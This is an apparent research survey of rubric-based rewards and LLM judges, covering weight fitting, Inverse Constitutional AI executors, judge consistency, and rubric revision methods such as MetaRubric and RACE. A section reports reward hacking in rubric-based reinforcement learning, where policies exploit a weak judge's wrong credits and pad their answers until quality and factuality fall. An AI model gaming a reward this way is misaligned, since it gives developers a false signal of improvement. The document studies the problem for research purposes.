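| Final response | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Helpfulness | 3.0 | 2.5 | 0.0 |

Across three models, the fixed weights scored between 0.1 and 3.0 points higher on safety, and from 1.0 point lower to 0.8 points higher on usefulness. Differences this small may be noise, so the main argument for fixed weights is that they are simpler and easier to reproduce.

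Removing a whole dimension had a larger effect. On Qwen3-8B, removing the response dimension lowered safety by 12.0 points, and removing the tool-choice dimension lowered it by 5.7. Removing the tool-input dimension raised safety by 6.2 points but lowered usefulness by 3.8. This is consistent with Gunjal and colleagues' finding that choosing the right criteria matters more than weighting them exactly.

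However, Loye and colleagues compared only two sensible sets of weights for four broad dimensions and did not vary the weights of individual criteria within them. In CARE, the system for emotional support, equal weights did much worse than learned ones. Small errors in the size of a weight may often be harmless, but a wrong sign, as in Gemma's weight for sycophancy, reverses the criterion's effect on the score.

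### Reading 89 weights together

Each item is easy to understand by itself. The one that Gaebler and colleagues print in full is nearly 300 words long, so 89 items of that length would total about 25,000 words, which a person could read in two hours. Nobody could keep all of them in mind while judging an answer. The fitted weights are listed in the accompanying data release, not in the paper.

The fitted weights are a bigger problem for legibility than the length of the list. A weight describes what an item adds when all the other items stay the same, so its meaning depends on the rest of the list. Suppose two items, "readable" and "easy to understand", always receive the same score. A given answer then gets the same reward whether their weights are 0.3 and 0, 0.15 and 0.15, or 0.6 and −0.3. A reader who saw the last pair might wrongly conclude that the reward discourages clarity.

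Real items overlap less than this, but Go and colleagues' weights show that the problem can arise with only 14 features. They fitted the same features to the same preference data twice, with a different model rating the features each time. These are some of the resulting weights (higher ratings are always meant to be better):

| Feature | Rated by GPT-3.5 | Rated by Flan-T5-XL |
|---|---|---|
| Enough detail | 0.235 | 0.244 |
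| Factuality | 0.187 | 0.227 |
| Helpfulness | 0.246 | 0.037 |
| Considers the user's context | 0.043 | 0.420 |
| Relevance | 0.071 | −0.056 |
| Readability | 0.184 | −0.120 |

The rank correlation between the two columns is only 0.27 over all 14 features, although Go and colleagues call the order of the weights generally consistent, except for a few features. People's preferences were the same in both cases, so a reader who took the second column as a description of those preferences would wrongly infer that people dislike readable answers. More likely, Flan-T5-XL rates readability poorly, or other features already account for it.

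The 89 weights could be even harder to interpret, because more items can overlap and the fit has no regulariser to discourage large weights that cancel out. The items also have different scales, so an item that varies from 0 to 4 can matter more than one that is almost always 0 but has a larger weight. Go and colleagues standardised their features to make the weights comparable, but Gaebler and colleagues describe no such step.

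The rubric is much more legible for comparing two particular answers. The difference between their rewards is the sum of each item's weight times the difference in its scores, so items with equal scores contribute nothing. If the answers differ on six items, a person can see from those six exactly how much each contributed, though they would still have to trust the scores or check them against the written scales. This breakdown is impossible with ARGO's late rubrics, because the judge combined the criteria itself.

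Finding a fault is harder without such an example. Gaebler and colleagues had a reason to look at sycophancy, because earlier research had found that rewards based on preferences can favour it. Someone without a particular fault in mind would have to check the sign of every weight, and some of the unexpected signs would be harmless results of overlap between items. To measure how legible the whole list is, researchers could reverse one important weight, give people the 89 items and count how many people find the change.

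## Inverse Constitutional AI: the same principles, different decisions

Anyone can use a calculator to check the decisions of a sum with fitted weights, like the one for Anthropic's constitution. Most learned lists of criteria have no weights, and developers give them to a judge that combines the criteria itself, as ARGO's late rubrics required. Inverse Constitutional AI (ICAI), which compresses preference data into a short list of principles, also uses such a judge. In June 2026, Clifford and colleagues kept such lists fixed and replaced the judge with simple voting rules, which chose a different answer from the judge's for about a quarter of the pairs.

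### Compressing choices into principles

Constitutional AI, a training method that Anthropic introduced in 2022, starts with principles that people have written and has a language model judge answers by them. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, start with the judgments and look for the principles. They want the list of at most n principles that lets a judge reproduce as many of the original choices as possible. Their algorithm has five steps:

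1. A language model reads a pair and its label and proposes principles that would explain the choice, such as "select the more polite output".
2. A clustering algorithm groups principles with similar meanings.
3. The algorithm keeps one principle at random from each group.
4. A model applies each remaining principle to the pairs and records whether it favours the first answer, favours the second or isn't relevant.
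5. The algorithm drops principles that don't help or that apply to fewer than 10% of pairs. It ranks the rest by correct votes minus incorrect ones and keeps the top n.

A judge then receives the list in its prompt. The testing and filtering in steps 4 and 5 matter most, because accuracy fell on every dataset when the researchers left them out.

The most informative experiment in Inverse Constitutional AI reversed the labels in AlpacaEval, a set of people's choices between answers to instructions, so that the less popular answer counted as preferred. GPT-4o agreed with only 27% of the reversed labels by default. With principles learned from 65 pairs, it agreed with 66% of the reversed labels on 65 other pairs. GPT-3.5-Turbo did no better than chance with the same principles, so their effect depends heavily on which model uses them.

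On the original labels, the principles made almost no difference, because GPT-4o's judgments already matched most of the annotators' preferences. A judge's high accuracy on ordinary preference data is therefore weak evidence that it used the principles. Findeis and colleagues also warn that a principle may match people's choices without having influenced them, and that several sets of principles may fit the same data equally well.

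### Discoverer, annotator and executor

Clifford and colleagues divide the process into three roles. The discoverer proposes principles. The annotator applies each principle to a pair of answers and votes for A, B or "not applicable". The executor turns the list of principles into a single choice. In ICAI the executor is a judge that reads both answers and the whole list and replies with one letter, so nobody can see how it settled a conflict between principles.

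Suppose a user asks how to remove red wine from a wool rug. Answer A recommends blotting the stain with cold water and mild soap. Answer B gives eight numbered steps, one of which uses bleach, which damages wool. Three invented principles vote as follows:

| Principle | Accuracy on training pairs | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| Gives correct and safe instructions | 68% | A |
| Uses numbered steps | 63% | B |
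| Gives more detail | 60% | B |

A majority vote picks B by two to one. A priority rule, which follows the most accurate principle that applies, picks A. A weighted sum picks A only if the first principle's weight exceeds the other two combined. The list permits all three results because it contains no rule for resolving conflicts. A judge would probably pick A, but prior information about wool and bleach may be enough for it to do so without any list.

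### The judge and the voting rules

The experiments used AlpacaEval, Chatbot Arena (votes by chatbot users) and PRISM (conversations, many on controversial topics, rated by people from varied backgrounds). AlpacaEval supplied 520 training pairs and 128 test pairs, and the other two datasets each supplied 800 training pairs and 400 test pairs. The researchers used six models with each dataset, from GPT-4o and DeepSeek v3.1 to the small GPT-5.4-nano, for a total of 18 combinations. For each combination, they selected 30 principles one at a time, each time adding the principle that most improved majority-vote accuracy on the training pairs.

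On the test pairs, the judge reproduced 64.5% of people's choices and majority vote reproduced 60.7%. The two agreed with each other 73.4% of the time. Since every pair has only two possible winners, exactly one executor is right whenever they disagree, and the three averages determine the rest:

| Result | Share of test pairs |
|---|---|
| Both right | 49.3% |
| Both wrong | 24.1% |
| Only the judge right | 15.2% |
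| Only majority vote right | 11.4% |

The judge was right on about 57% of the disputed pairs, so whatever rule it followed was slightly better than counting votes.

Part of the judge's advantage over the majority rule came from poor principles. On AlpacaEval, half of the 30 principles selected for DeepSeek v3.1 applied to at most about two of the 520 training pairs. These rarely used principles had a median training accuracy of 100%, which is easy to achieve on two pairs, and more than half of them applied to no test pairs. One principle on AlpacaEval favoured answers with more specific hashtags. When no principle applies, the majority rule picks whichever answer comes first, while a judge can still use its own preferences. Clifford and colleagues report no results for a judge without principles, so it is unclear how much of the 64.5%, if any, depends on the principles.

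The researchers chose principles to suit majority vote, which also put it at a disadvantage on new pairs. Its accuracy was 69.5% in training and fell by almost nine points on the test pairs, while the judge's fell by two. When the researchers instead ranked principles by their individual results in a separate comparison, the judge's lead shrank from 3.0 points to 1.4.

They also trained decision trees, which check one principle at a time and branch on its vote. These did worse than majority vote, and one likely reason is that a tree needs a huge number of branches to count votes. Suppose 29 principles all apply. A branch can end in "A" only after 15 votes for A, which leaves at most 14 votes unchecked. That branch covers at most 2¹⁴ of the 2²⁸ vote patterns in which A wins, so the tree needs at least 16,384 branches ending in A. A priority rule needs only 59 endings in total. A small tree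 is therefore likely to resemble a priority rule, even if counting would fit people's choices better.

### The same principle, applied by different models

Majority vote makes the counting visible, but a language model still casts the votes. To see how far these votes depend on the model, Clifford and colleagues had all six models apply the same 60 principles, ten from each discoverer. Two models agreed 82.8% of the time on whether a principle applied. When both treated it as applicable, they voted for the same answer 72.2% of the time. (The paper's introduction gives 73.0%, but its detailed results assign that figure to the improved principles of ICAI+.)

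When a model applied the same principles twice, its votes matched only 80.5% of the time. This is surprisingly low, because the researchers set the temperature to zero, which should make a model's output nearly repeatable. The three larger models (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek v3.1) agreed with one another on about 79% of votes, almost as often as a single model agreed with itself. GPT-5.4-nano agreed with the others on only about 66%, which lowered the average. Most of the disagreement between models would therefore probably remain if one model did all the voting.

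The instructions may have caused some of this instability. The annotator had to be decisive and, when uncertain, choose the answer that "fits better overall", so its general assessment of an answer could affect its vote on a narrow matter such as formatting. The annotator also voted on several principles in one request, and *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) reports that the verdict on one criterion can change with the other criteria in the request, even when the answer stays the same.

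People also differ in how they apply criteria. Pan and colleagues studied MultiPref, a dataset in which four people compare each pair of answers on helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness, and also choose an overall winner. They tested a strict rule under which an answer wins only if it is better on at least one criterion and worse on none. When they applied the rule to a person's own criterion scores, it contradicted that person's overall choice in 0.6% of 2,707 comparisons. When they applied it to the average scores of the other three people, it contradicted that person's choice in 28.8%. The first figure may be too low, since people may adjust their criterion scores to fit a choice they have already made. Still, the rule was the same both times, so a transparent executor can't make up for an annotator who reads the criteria differently.

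The choice of discoverer can also give readers quite different ideas of what the same people wanted. On PRISM, judges using the lists by DeepSeek v3.1 and GPT-4o-mini reproduced nearly the same share of test choices, 65.7% and 66.0%. But the first ten principles on DeepSeek's list favour answers that consider relationships, express understanding and stay in character, while GPT-4o-mini's favour answers that invite the user to elaborate, avoid repetition and give advice on cash flow.

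### Filtering and rewriting in ICAI+

ICAI+ changes only how the principles are produced. It tests each candidate principle on up to 100 training pairs and discards it early if it rarely applies or is often wrong. For most of the models, the minimums were 2% coverage and 55% accuracy. If a candidate's accuracy is between 55% and 65%, ICAI+ gives the discoverer pairs where the principle failed and pairs where it succeeded, and the discoverer rewrites it to correct the failures without losing the successes. The rewritten principle goes through the same tests.

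The early cut is rather harsh. ICAI+ discards a principle that gets at most two of its first five votes right, and a principle that is right 65% of the time in general has a 24% chance of doing so. Rewriting seems to help, because majority votes among ten rewritten principles were more accurate than those among ten that had only passed the filter.

Many of the resulting principles contain exceptions. One favours concrete details except when the user asks for brevity. This exception writes down a decision the executor would otherwise make, so people can read and change it. Other exceptions are less precise, such as a preference for complete information unless "excessive detail obscures accuracy", which leaves the annotator to decide when detail is excessive.

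| Executor | Accuracy, ICAI | Accuracy, ICAI+ | Agreement with judge, ICAI | Agreement with judge, ICAI+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | 64.5% | 65.5% | – | – |
| Majority vote | 60.7% | 64.6% | 73.4% | 78.4% |
| Priority rule | 60.1% | 62.5% | 71.0% | 75.2% |
| Many trees combined (LightGBM) | 61.3% | 64.6% | 72.8% | 76.5% |
| One decision tree | 58.0% | 62.3% | 67.3% | 74.8% |

The better principles raised majority vote's accuracy by 3.9 points and the judge's by only 1.0, which suggests that the judge had been compensating for faults in the original lists. The remaining gap of 0.9 points is well within the margin of error, so a developer could replace the opaque judge with a vote count and lose very little accuracy.

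The two executors are equally accurate, but they disagree on 21.6% of pairs, and each is right on about half of those. If a developer used either one to label training data, more than one label in five would depend on which was chosen. Closer agreement between executors also doesn't show that either is more faithful to people. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) found that clarifying a rubric's wording made judges agree more with one another but not with human raters.

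### Ranges of weights

An executor can also leave a pair undecided when the written criteria don't settle it. Pan and colleagues tried this on HUMAINE, in which people compare two models on four criteria and choose an overall winner. Their strict rule gave a winner in 78.0% of 30,425 comparisons. Where the person had also chosen a winner, the two winners differed only 0.9% of the time.

To decide more cases, they required every weight to be between 0.20 and 0.40 and picked a winner only if it led under every permitted combination of weights. A model that wins on three criteria and loses on the fourth has a margin of at least 0.20 + 0.20 + 0.20 − 0.40 = 0.20, so it always wins. If it wins on two, loses on one and ties on one, the margin can fall to zero, so the pair stays undecided.

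This decided another 756 comparisons, with an error rate of 3.9% on them, and raised coverage to 80.5%. The benefit is small, but a person can read the range of weights and change it if they disagree. The developer could send the undecided pairs to people, or to a judge and record its decisions separately.

### Removing, replacing and reversing the text

Other researchers have changed the rubric to see whether the judge's verdict changes. Removing a single criterion often has little effect. In *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (2026), a judge used five learned criteria to decide whether an agent had completed its task. Removing the most important one lowered accuracy from 77.4% to 75.8%. Even with all five, agreement beyond chance was very low (kappa 0.09), so the judge would probably keep most of that accuracy without any of the criteria.

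Replacing the whole rubric can have a large effect if the new one is much better or worse. Kawabata and Sugawara also compared good and bad rubrics using a judge based on Tulu3-8B. It chose correctly 50.3% of the time without a rubric, 58.5% with a good one and 39.6% with a bad one. In *RubricBench*, extra computation did not close the gap between models' rubrics and expert-written ones. These results would be hard to explain if judges ignored the rubric's text.

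A more direct test is to reverse a criterion and keep the answer the same. Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) did this with HealthBench criteria in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*. The judge, Qwen2.5-7B, reversed its verdict for only 16.8% of answers by a Gemma model and 32.2% of answers by a Llama model. They also kept the criterion the same and compared an answer written to meet it with one written to violate it. The verdict changed as expected in 37.7% of 493 pairs.

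These figures probably exaggerate the problem. The judge is a small, older model, and the even older Mistral-7B wrote the reversed criteria and the paired answers, which the researchers checked by hand. Some reversals also shouldn't change the verdict. For example, an answer that mentions no dose fails both "gives the correct dose" and "gives an incorrect dose". Even so, a judge that keeps its verdict in at least two thirds of cases when the criterion is reversed isn't a reliable guide to what the written criterion requires.

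Bagaria and colleagues also trained a classifier that predicted the judge's verdicts better than chance from the criterion alone. They warn that the wording may influence the verdict. *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026) interprets the same finding more favourably, as a sign that the rubric sets how strict the judge is. Both may be partly right, because answers of any kind fail demanding criteria more often.

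Rewording a rubric without changing its meaning can also affect a judge's ratings. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026) reversed the numbers on a rating scale but kept the description of each level. A judge that followed the descriptions would give the same ratings after conversion back to the original scale. In all 35 combinations of judge and benchmark, the converted ratings agreed with the original ones no better than those from a repeat run did. GPT-4o-mini showed the largest drop in agreement on three of the benchmarks.

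Reasoning solves part of the problem. Pan and colleagues tested the six smaller judges without it and gave them the exact result on every criterion. The judges still picked winners against their instructions in 9% to 81% of 1,345 conflicts. In a related test with reasoning, three models broke the rule twice in 9,720 judgments.

With real answers, the judge also has to decide how well each one meets the criteria. On MultiPref pairs where all four people saw the same conflict, GPT-6.1-sol picked a winner in 16 of 45 valid cases. Each time, it applied the rule correctly to its own scores, which contained no conflict. Better reasoning therefore corrected the model's mistakes in applying the rule, but the model still scored some answers differently from people.

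Judges can also apply a standard of their own instead of the rubric's criterion. In an example from *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026), a judge accepted an answer in English because the user had written in English, although the rubric required something else.

Written criteria determine a judge's decisions most when they include an answer to compare with. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) tested judges on exam questions with marking schemes. Small, cheap judges gave nearly the same scores as expensive ones, and the choice of judge accounted for only 0.2% of the variation in scores. Without the marking scheme, scores rose and the judges disagreed more. Nearly all of the scheme's effect came from the official answer. ICAI's principles about detail, format and tone contain no such answer, so decisions based on them depend far more on the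 judge.

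## Training a model against a rubric: exploitation, revision and cheaper scoring

When a judge misapplies a criterion, it loses a little accuracy on a fixed set of answers. In training, the same mistake can grow because the policy keeps producing new answers and shifts towards the ones that scored well. A rubric that ranks existing answers correctly may therefore fail on the new answers the policy learns to produce.

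In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured the extent of reward hacking, which means raising the measured reward without improving what it was supposed to measure. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on about 12,500 medical prompts and, in separate runs, about 19,800 science prompts. Each prompt had its own rubric.

### Errors of the judge and gaps in the rubric

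Their reward covers both desirable and undesirable criteria:

R = [Σ₊ wⱼgⱼ + Σ₋ |wⱼ|(1 − gⱼ)] / Σ|wⱼ|

Here gⱼ is 1 if the judge finds that criterion j is true of the answer, and 0 otherwise. The first sum runs over criteria with positive weights and the second over those with negative weights, so an answer earns credit for avoiding an error. Suppose a rubric gives 3 points for recommending a blood test, 2 for explaining when to seek urgent care, and −5 for prescribing antibiotics without a sign of infection. An answer that recommends the test and does nothing else scores (3 + 5) / 10, or 0.8. A blank answer scores 0.5, which looks generous but does no harm in GRPO, because only differences between answers to the same prompt count. (All the weights in the experiments were positive, so the second sum was empty.)

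A rising reward can be misleading because the judge may credit criteria that the answer doesn't meet, or the rubric may omit something important. To detect judge errors, Mahmoud and colleagues had three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) mark the same answers with the same rubrics. Only the judge differs, so any difference in reward comes from the judge. To detect omissions, they had the stronger models compare answers from before and after training, once with the rubric and once without it. Each of the three models agreed with human graders about as well as human graders agree with one another, though their judgments are not ground truth.

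### Rising rewards from a weak judge

The main measure is the exploitation rate. Every 25 training steps, the researchers took the criteria that the training judge had newly credited since the last check and calculated what share of them, by weight, all three panel members rejected. If the judge newly credits 20 equally weighted criteria and the panel unanimously rejects 13, the rate is 65%.

| | GPT-4o-mini as judge | GPT-OSS-120B as judge |
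|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the panel before training, medical | 82.9% | 92.1% |
| Agreement with the panel before training, science | 75.8% | 92.1% |
| Exploitation rate, medical | 39%, rising to 65% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Exploitation rate, science | 63%, rising to 75% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

Gunjal and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini as the judge. It wrongly credited only about 10% of all criteria on the untrained model's medical answers, but by the end of training, nearly two thirds of its new credits were wrong. An accuracy test on existing answers would have given little warning of this. Larger policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed the same pattern.

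Part of the increase may come from how it is measured. A judge's verdicts vary from one check to the next, and once real progress slows, this variation accounts for a larger share of the new credits. But this variation can't explain why the reward from GPT-4o-mini kept climbing while the panel's reward levelled off. On HealthBench, the policy trained with GPT-4o-mini peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B improved until the end.

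In 36% of the 53,447 wrong credits, the judge accepted part of a compound requirement, such as one of two facts. In 35% it credited something the answer only implied, and in 29% it accepted a related topic in place of the exact claim. GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many mistakes as GPT-OSS-120B, but in almost the same proportions. Splitting compound criteria, as Gaebler and colleagues did with Claude's constitution, might prevent some of these mistakes, but it would make the rubric longer.

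A stronger judge costs more, so Mahmoud and colleagues also looked for a cheap sign that training should stop. They put the rubric in the policy's own prompt, sampled ten answers, and compared the probability that the policy gives those answers with and without the rubric:

Δ = (mean log-probability per token without the rubric) − (the same with the rubric)

If the two averages are −0.60 and −0.50, Δ is −0.10. As Δ approaches zero, the policy writes more as if it had been given the rubric. Within each run, Δ correlated at 0.91 to 0.97 with the panel's reward and peaked within 100 steps of that reward's peak. An error of up to 100 steps is fairly large for a run that peaks at step 200, but the training reward gave no signal of when to stop, and computing Δ takes no judge calls.

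### A good judge with an incomplete rubric

The stronger judge didn't solve the other problem. In the medical run with GPT-OSS-120B, the panel preferred the trained model's answer on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric. Without the rubric, it preferred the untrained model's answer on 78.4%. The panel also rated the answers from 1 to 7 without the rubric:

| Quality | Change after training |
|---|---|
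| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Overall quality | −1.02 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |

The policy had learned to include more in its answers. Mahmoud and colleagues classified 12,956 criteria and found that 90.2% of the weight went to including things such as facts, disclaimers and formatting. Only 8.6% went to checking that claims were true or that something was absent. During training, the share of inclusion criteria that answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share for the others fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Answers grew longer and made more false claims. Falsehoods are harder to cover in a rubric than required facts because nobody can list every falsehood that might appear in an answer.

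This evidence is correlational, since nobody retrained the model with heavier penalties for errors to see whether quality recovered. No human raters compared the answers. Some readers might prefer the longer ones, though the drop in factual correctness is hard to defend as a matter of taste. The HealthBench score also rose throughout this run, so it is a poor check for this fault. HealthBench is itself a rubric, and 76% of its weight is on what an answer contains.

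Replacing GPT-4o-mini with a better judge, GPT-OSS-120B, reduced the fall in overall quality from 2.26 points to 0.95 on medical prompts and from 1.65 to 0.31 on science prompts.

### MetaRubric: revising criteria between stages

If a policy can exploit a fixed rubric, developers could revise the rubric as the policy changes. Fan and Yoon (2026), in *MetaRubric*, start from a fault they call vacuous credit, in which a judge accepts a criterion even though the response contains none of the required content. In their example, a patient asks how often to have check-ups after a stent procedure, and the rubric requires the model to ask where the patient lives. The model instead says that guidelines differ between regions, and the judge still marks the criterion as met.

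To see how common this is, they took 1,000 answers that had earned credit and had GPT-5.5 delete everything that met the criterion. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit in 82.0% of cases and GPT-5.4-mini in 69.8%. When GPT-5.5 deleted only generic statements instead, GPT-4o-mini gave credit in 93.1% of cases and GPT-5.4-mini in 95.0%.

One such error can reverse the direction of a GRPO update. Suppose four answers score 0.70, 0.60, 0.60 and 0.50, and 0.20 of the top score is vacuous credit. The top answer is 0.10 above the mean, so training makes it more likely. Without the vacuous credit, it would score 0.50, which is 0.05 below the new mean, and training would make it less likely.

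MetaRubric alternates between training the policy and adjusting the rubric:

1. A model writes a counterfactual version of each prompt that changes one relevant fact, such as the patient's age, and adapts the rubric to match. The policy answers both versions.
2. The judge gives each criterion three scores from 0 to 1: whether the answer satisfies it, whether the required content is present, and whether the evidence supports it. The lowest score counts, so missing content earns nothing. The reward also falls if the answer as a whole is poorly supported, irrelevant, incoherent or padded.
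3. For most tasks, a small model then tries to answer multiple-choice questions about the case using only the policy's answer. Its score adds to the reward with a coefficient of 0.3.
4. At the end of a stage, groups of criteria that the policy fails more often than average gain weight and the others lose weight. In the published configuration, no weight can move more than about 20% from its starting value.
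5. A model proposes clearer wording for a criterion, for example "asks for the patient's location" instead of "considers the patient's location". The new wording must improve agreement with reference verdicts on 20 held-out cases by more than two percentage points, and a separate review must find that the requirement is unchanged.

The revisions affected a large part of each rubric collection:

| Training data | Criteria | Revised at least once | Average words, before and after |
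|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 10,448 | 4,727 (45.2%) | 40.8 → 46.3 |
| PubMedQA (questions about research abstracts) | 2,949 | 879 (29.8%) | 14.3 → 18.2 |
| MMOral-RL (dental X-rays) | 8,672 | 5,259 (60.6%) | 16.9 → 22.5 |

The HealthBench count of 4,727 revisions is hard to reconcile with the published settings, which allow at most one proposal between stages. Fan and Yoon kept HealthBench's Hard subset for testing, which left 4,000 conversations. Three passes over the paired prompts, at 18 per update, would give about 1,330 updates, too few to produce that many revisions even with one after every update. Perhaps the one-proposal limit applies to each prompt.

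The safeguards are also not fully independent, because GPT-5.4-mini judges the answers, proposes and reviews the revisions, and supplies the reference verdicts, all in separate calls. If it consistently misreads a criterion, the misreading can pass every check.

### What revision adds, and what it costs

Fan and Yoon report gains of 6.0 to 20.4 points on PubMedQA over plain GRPO. Most of that disappears in a comparison with other optimisers, including GSPO and two modified versions of GRPO:

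| Policy | GRPO | Best other optimiser | MetaRubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 72.4% | 76.6% | 78.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.0% | 76.6% | 76.8% |
| Gemma-e2b | 51.6% | 70.8% | 72.0% |

The test has 500 questions, so the advantage over the best alternative is between one and nine questions, from a single training run each.

Fan and Yoon also tested parts of their method separately. With Qwen3-4B, the full method scored 13.02 on HealthBench-Hard, but only 9.85 when they froze the rubric's wording and weights and kept everything else. Plain GRPO scored 10.56, so the extra evidence checks and questions apparently didn't help without revision. A new policy trained on the finished rubric from the start scored 9.04, barely above the untrained model's 8.83. Fan and Yoon conclude that the sequence of revisions matters because each version of the rubric suits the errors the policy was making at the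 time. They may be right, but variation between runs could also explain much of these differences.

The paper gives no total for the extra compute. Each update uses 144 answers, and the judge scores each answer on all the criteria in one call. Between stages, the method regrades up to 96 answers and tests a proposed revision on 20 cases. Training saves the model every ten updates. If a stage is also ten updates long, the regrading and testing add roughly a tenth to the number of judge calls. Developers also have to prepare the counterfactual prompts and multiple-choice questions once, and run a small model to answer those questions during training.

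### RACE: training the policy and rubric writer together

A rubric also becomes useless once every answer satisfies all of it, because equal scores leave GRPO nothing to learn from. One remedy is to train a rubric writer alongside the policy. The earlier system EvoLM alternates between 50 steps of policy training and 50 of rubric training. In *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found that under this schedule, all answers in a group received the same reward in 27–32% of groups up to step 800 and in 44% at step 1,000.

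Their own system, RACE, switches when the rewards stop being informative. Qwen3-8B acts as both policy and rubric writer, and the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B is the judge:

1. The model writes one rubric for a prompt and then eight answers. The judge reads the whole rubric and gives each answer a single score.
2. If the scores vary enough, the group updates the policy. If both the scores and the answers are nearly uniform, RACE discards the group. If the answers differ but the scores don't, RACE treats the rubric as the cause and stores the highest- and lowest-scoring answers.
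3. Once high, nearly uniform scores become common (initially 40% of groups, on a moving average), training switches to the rubric writer. It writes eight new rubrics for each stored pair.
4. When the new rubrics stop improving, training returns to the policy. RACE adjusts its thresholds as it goes, aiming for phases of about 25 and 12 steps.

The reward for a new rubric depends on the margin between the scores of the two stored answers:

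reward = clip(new margin / max(old margin, 0.05), −1, 1)

Suppose the old scores were 0.90 and 0.88, a margin of 0.02. A new rubric that gives 0.90 and 0.86 earns 0.04 / 0.05, or 0.8. A rubric that reverses the order by the same margin earns −0.8, even if the reversed order is right. The reward doesn't use a human judgment or reference answer to determine which answer is better, so the writer learns to widen the old rubric's margins whether or not its ordering was correct. This restores differences between scores but does not ensure that they are faithful to people's preferences.

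The results nevertheless bear directly on whether ranking ability carries over to training. The middle column gives accuracy on RewardBench2, and the last column gives the trained policy's average on eight tests of mathematics, code, reasoning and knowledge:

| Source of the reward | RewardBench2 | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork reward model | 86.4 | 63.5 |
| Rubric-ARM | 56.1 | 70.8 |
| EvoLM | 46.0 | 71.3 |
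| RACE | 49.2 | 73.0 |

The Skywork reward model was by far the best at ranking existing answers, but it produced the weakest policy. Two reasoning tests account for nearly 60% of its shortfall against RACE. None of the eight tests measures whether people like the answers, so Skywork may have been a better guide to qualities outside these tests. The rubrics also had to work with a very small judge on RewardBench2. Still, a developer choosing a reward by benchmark accuracy would have picked the wrong one here.

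RACE's lead over EvoLM is less secure. Chen and colleagues ran RACE three times but took the other results from earlier reports. Changing either RACE's target phase lengths or its target share of groups to set aside lowered its average to 71.4, about the same as EvoLM's. New rubrics also did little to reduce the share of uninformative groups, those in which every answer got the same reward. That share was about 24% near step 50 and 22% near step 700, and in nearly all of these groups every answer scored at least 0.8. The rubrics became more demanding only about as fast as the policy improved.

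Each policy update takes 512 judge calls, and each rubric update takes 512 new rubrics and 1,024 judge calls. Over 500 policy updates, RACE also made 200 rubric updates, which added about 205,000 judge calls to the 256,000 for the policy, an increase of 80%.

### Auditing a text that changes

Both methods make a rubric harder to audit. Chen and colleagues tracked the rubric for one prompt, which asks for the largest area of a rectangle with a perimeter of 48. At step 50 the rubric had five criteria, including the correct value of 144. At step 350 it had four, and one required the substitution y = 24 − x. At step 700 it had five again and no longer required that substitution. A correct answer that took another route could have lost credit at step 350 but not at step 700.

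RACE writes 32,000 rubrics for scoring answers over 500 policy updates, so people can check only a sample, as with Rubric-RM. But they would learn little about the rubrics that shaped the policy earlier from a sample taken at the end of training. On average, the criteria became more specific during training, with the share that named a concrete expected value rising from 10.1% to 18.0%.

MetaRubric is easier to follow because each revision starts from a known text and is supposed to preserve its meaning. A developer could log every change, but reading 4,727 revised HealthBench criteria at one minute each would take about 79 hours, and the reader would also need the weights used at each stage. Training on the final rubric from the start reproduced only 5% of the gain on HealthBench-Hard, so the final rubric can't replace the log.

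### Why equal sums can hide different answers

Rubric Response Theory (RRT), the method in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, changes how verdicts are combined into a score but keeps the rubric's text the same. A weighted sum gives two answers the same reward if their totals match, even if they met different criteria. RRT instead treats the criteria like exam questions and estimates an answer's quality as the level that best explains its whole pattern of passes and failures.

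Item response theory, which psychologists developed for tests, gives each question a difficulty b and a discrimination a, which measures how sharply the question separates strong from weak candidates. In RRT, an answer of quality z meets a criterion with probability

P = Φ(a(z − b))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. At z = b the probability is 50%. RRT assumes beforehand that quality follows a normal distribution around zero, and it takes the most probable z as the reward.

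Suppose a rubric for "Why does ice float?" has two criteria worth one point each. Stating that ice is less dense than water has a difficulty of 0, and explaining the open lattice has a difficulty of 2. Both have a discrimination of 1. Answer A mentions only density and answer B only the lattice, so each scores 1 out of 2. For each possible quality, RRT multiplies the probability of the verdicts by the prior probability of that quality. Leaving out a constant, and with a prior variance of 1, this gives:

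| Quality z | Answer A (density only) | Answer B (lattice only) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.489 | 0.0114 |
| 0.43 | **0.572** | 0.0177 |
| 0.62 | 0.554 | **0.0185** |
| 1 | 0.429 | 0.0153 |

A's most probable quality is 0.43 and B's is 0.62, so B gets the higher reward. If these were the only answers in a GRPO group, the sum would give both an advantage of zero, while RRT would give B +1 and A −1, because GRPO rescales even a small difference.

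An answer that meets only the harder of two criteria can score lower than one that meets only the easier. If the difficulties were −2 and 0, the first answer would get −0.62 and the second −0.43. Surprising verdicts are stronger evidence, and failing a very easy criterion is more surprising than passing one of medium difficulty. Meeting an additional criterion always raises the reward, so RRT can reorder two answers only when each meets a criterion the other doesn't.

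RRT ignores the points a developer assigns to the criteria, because it measures how informative a verdict is about quality, not how much the criterion should matter. In the ice example, B wins even though the original rubric treated density as essential and the lattice as only important. RRT also assumes that all the criteria reflect one shared quality, so it is a poor fit for a rubric that trades brevity against detail.

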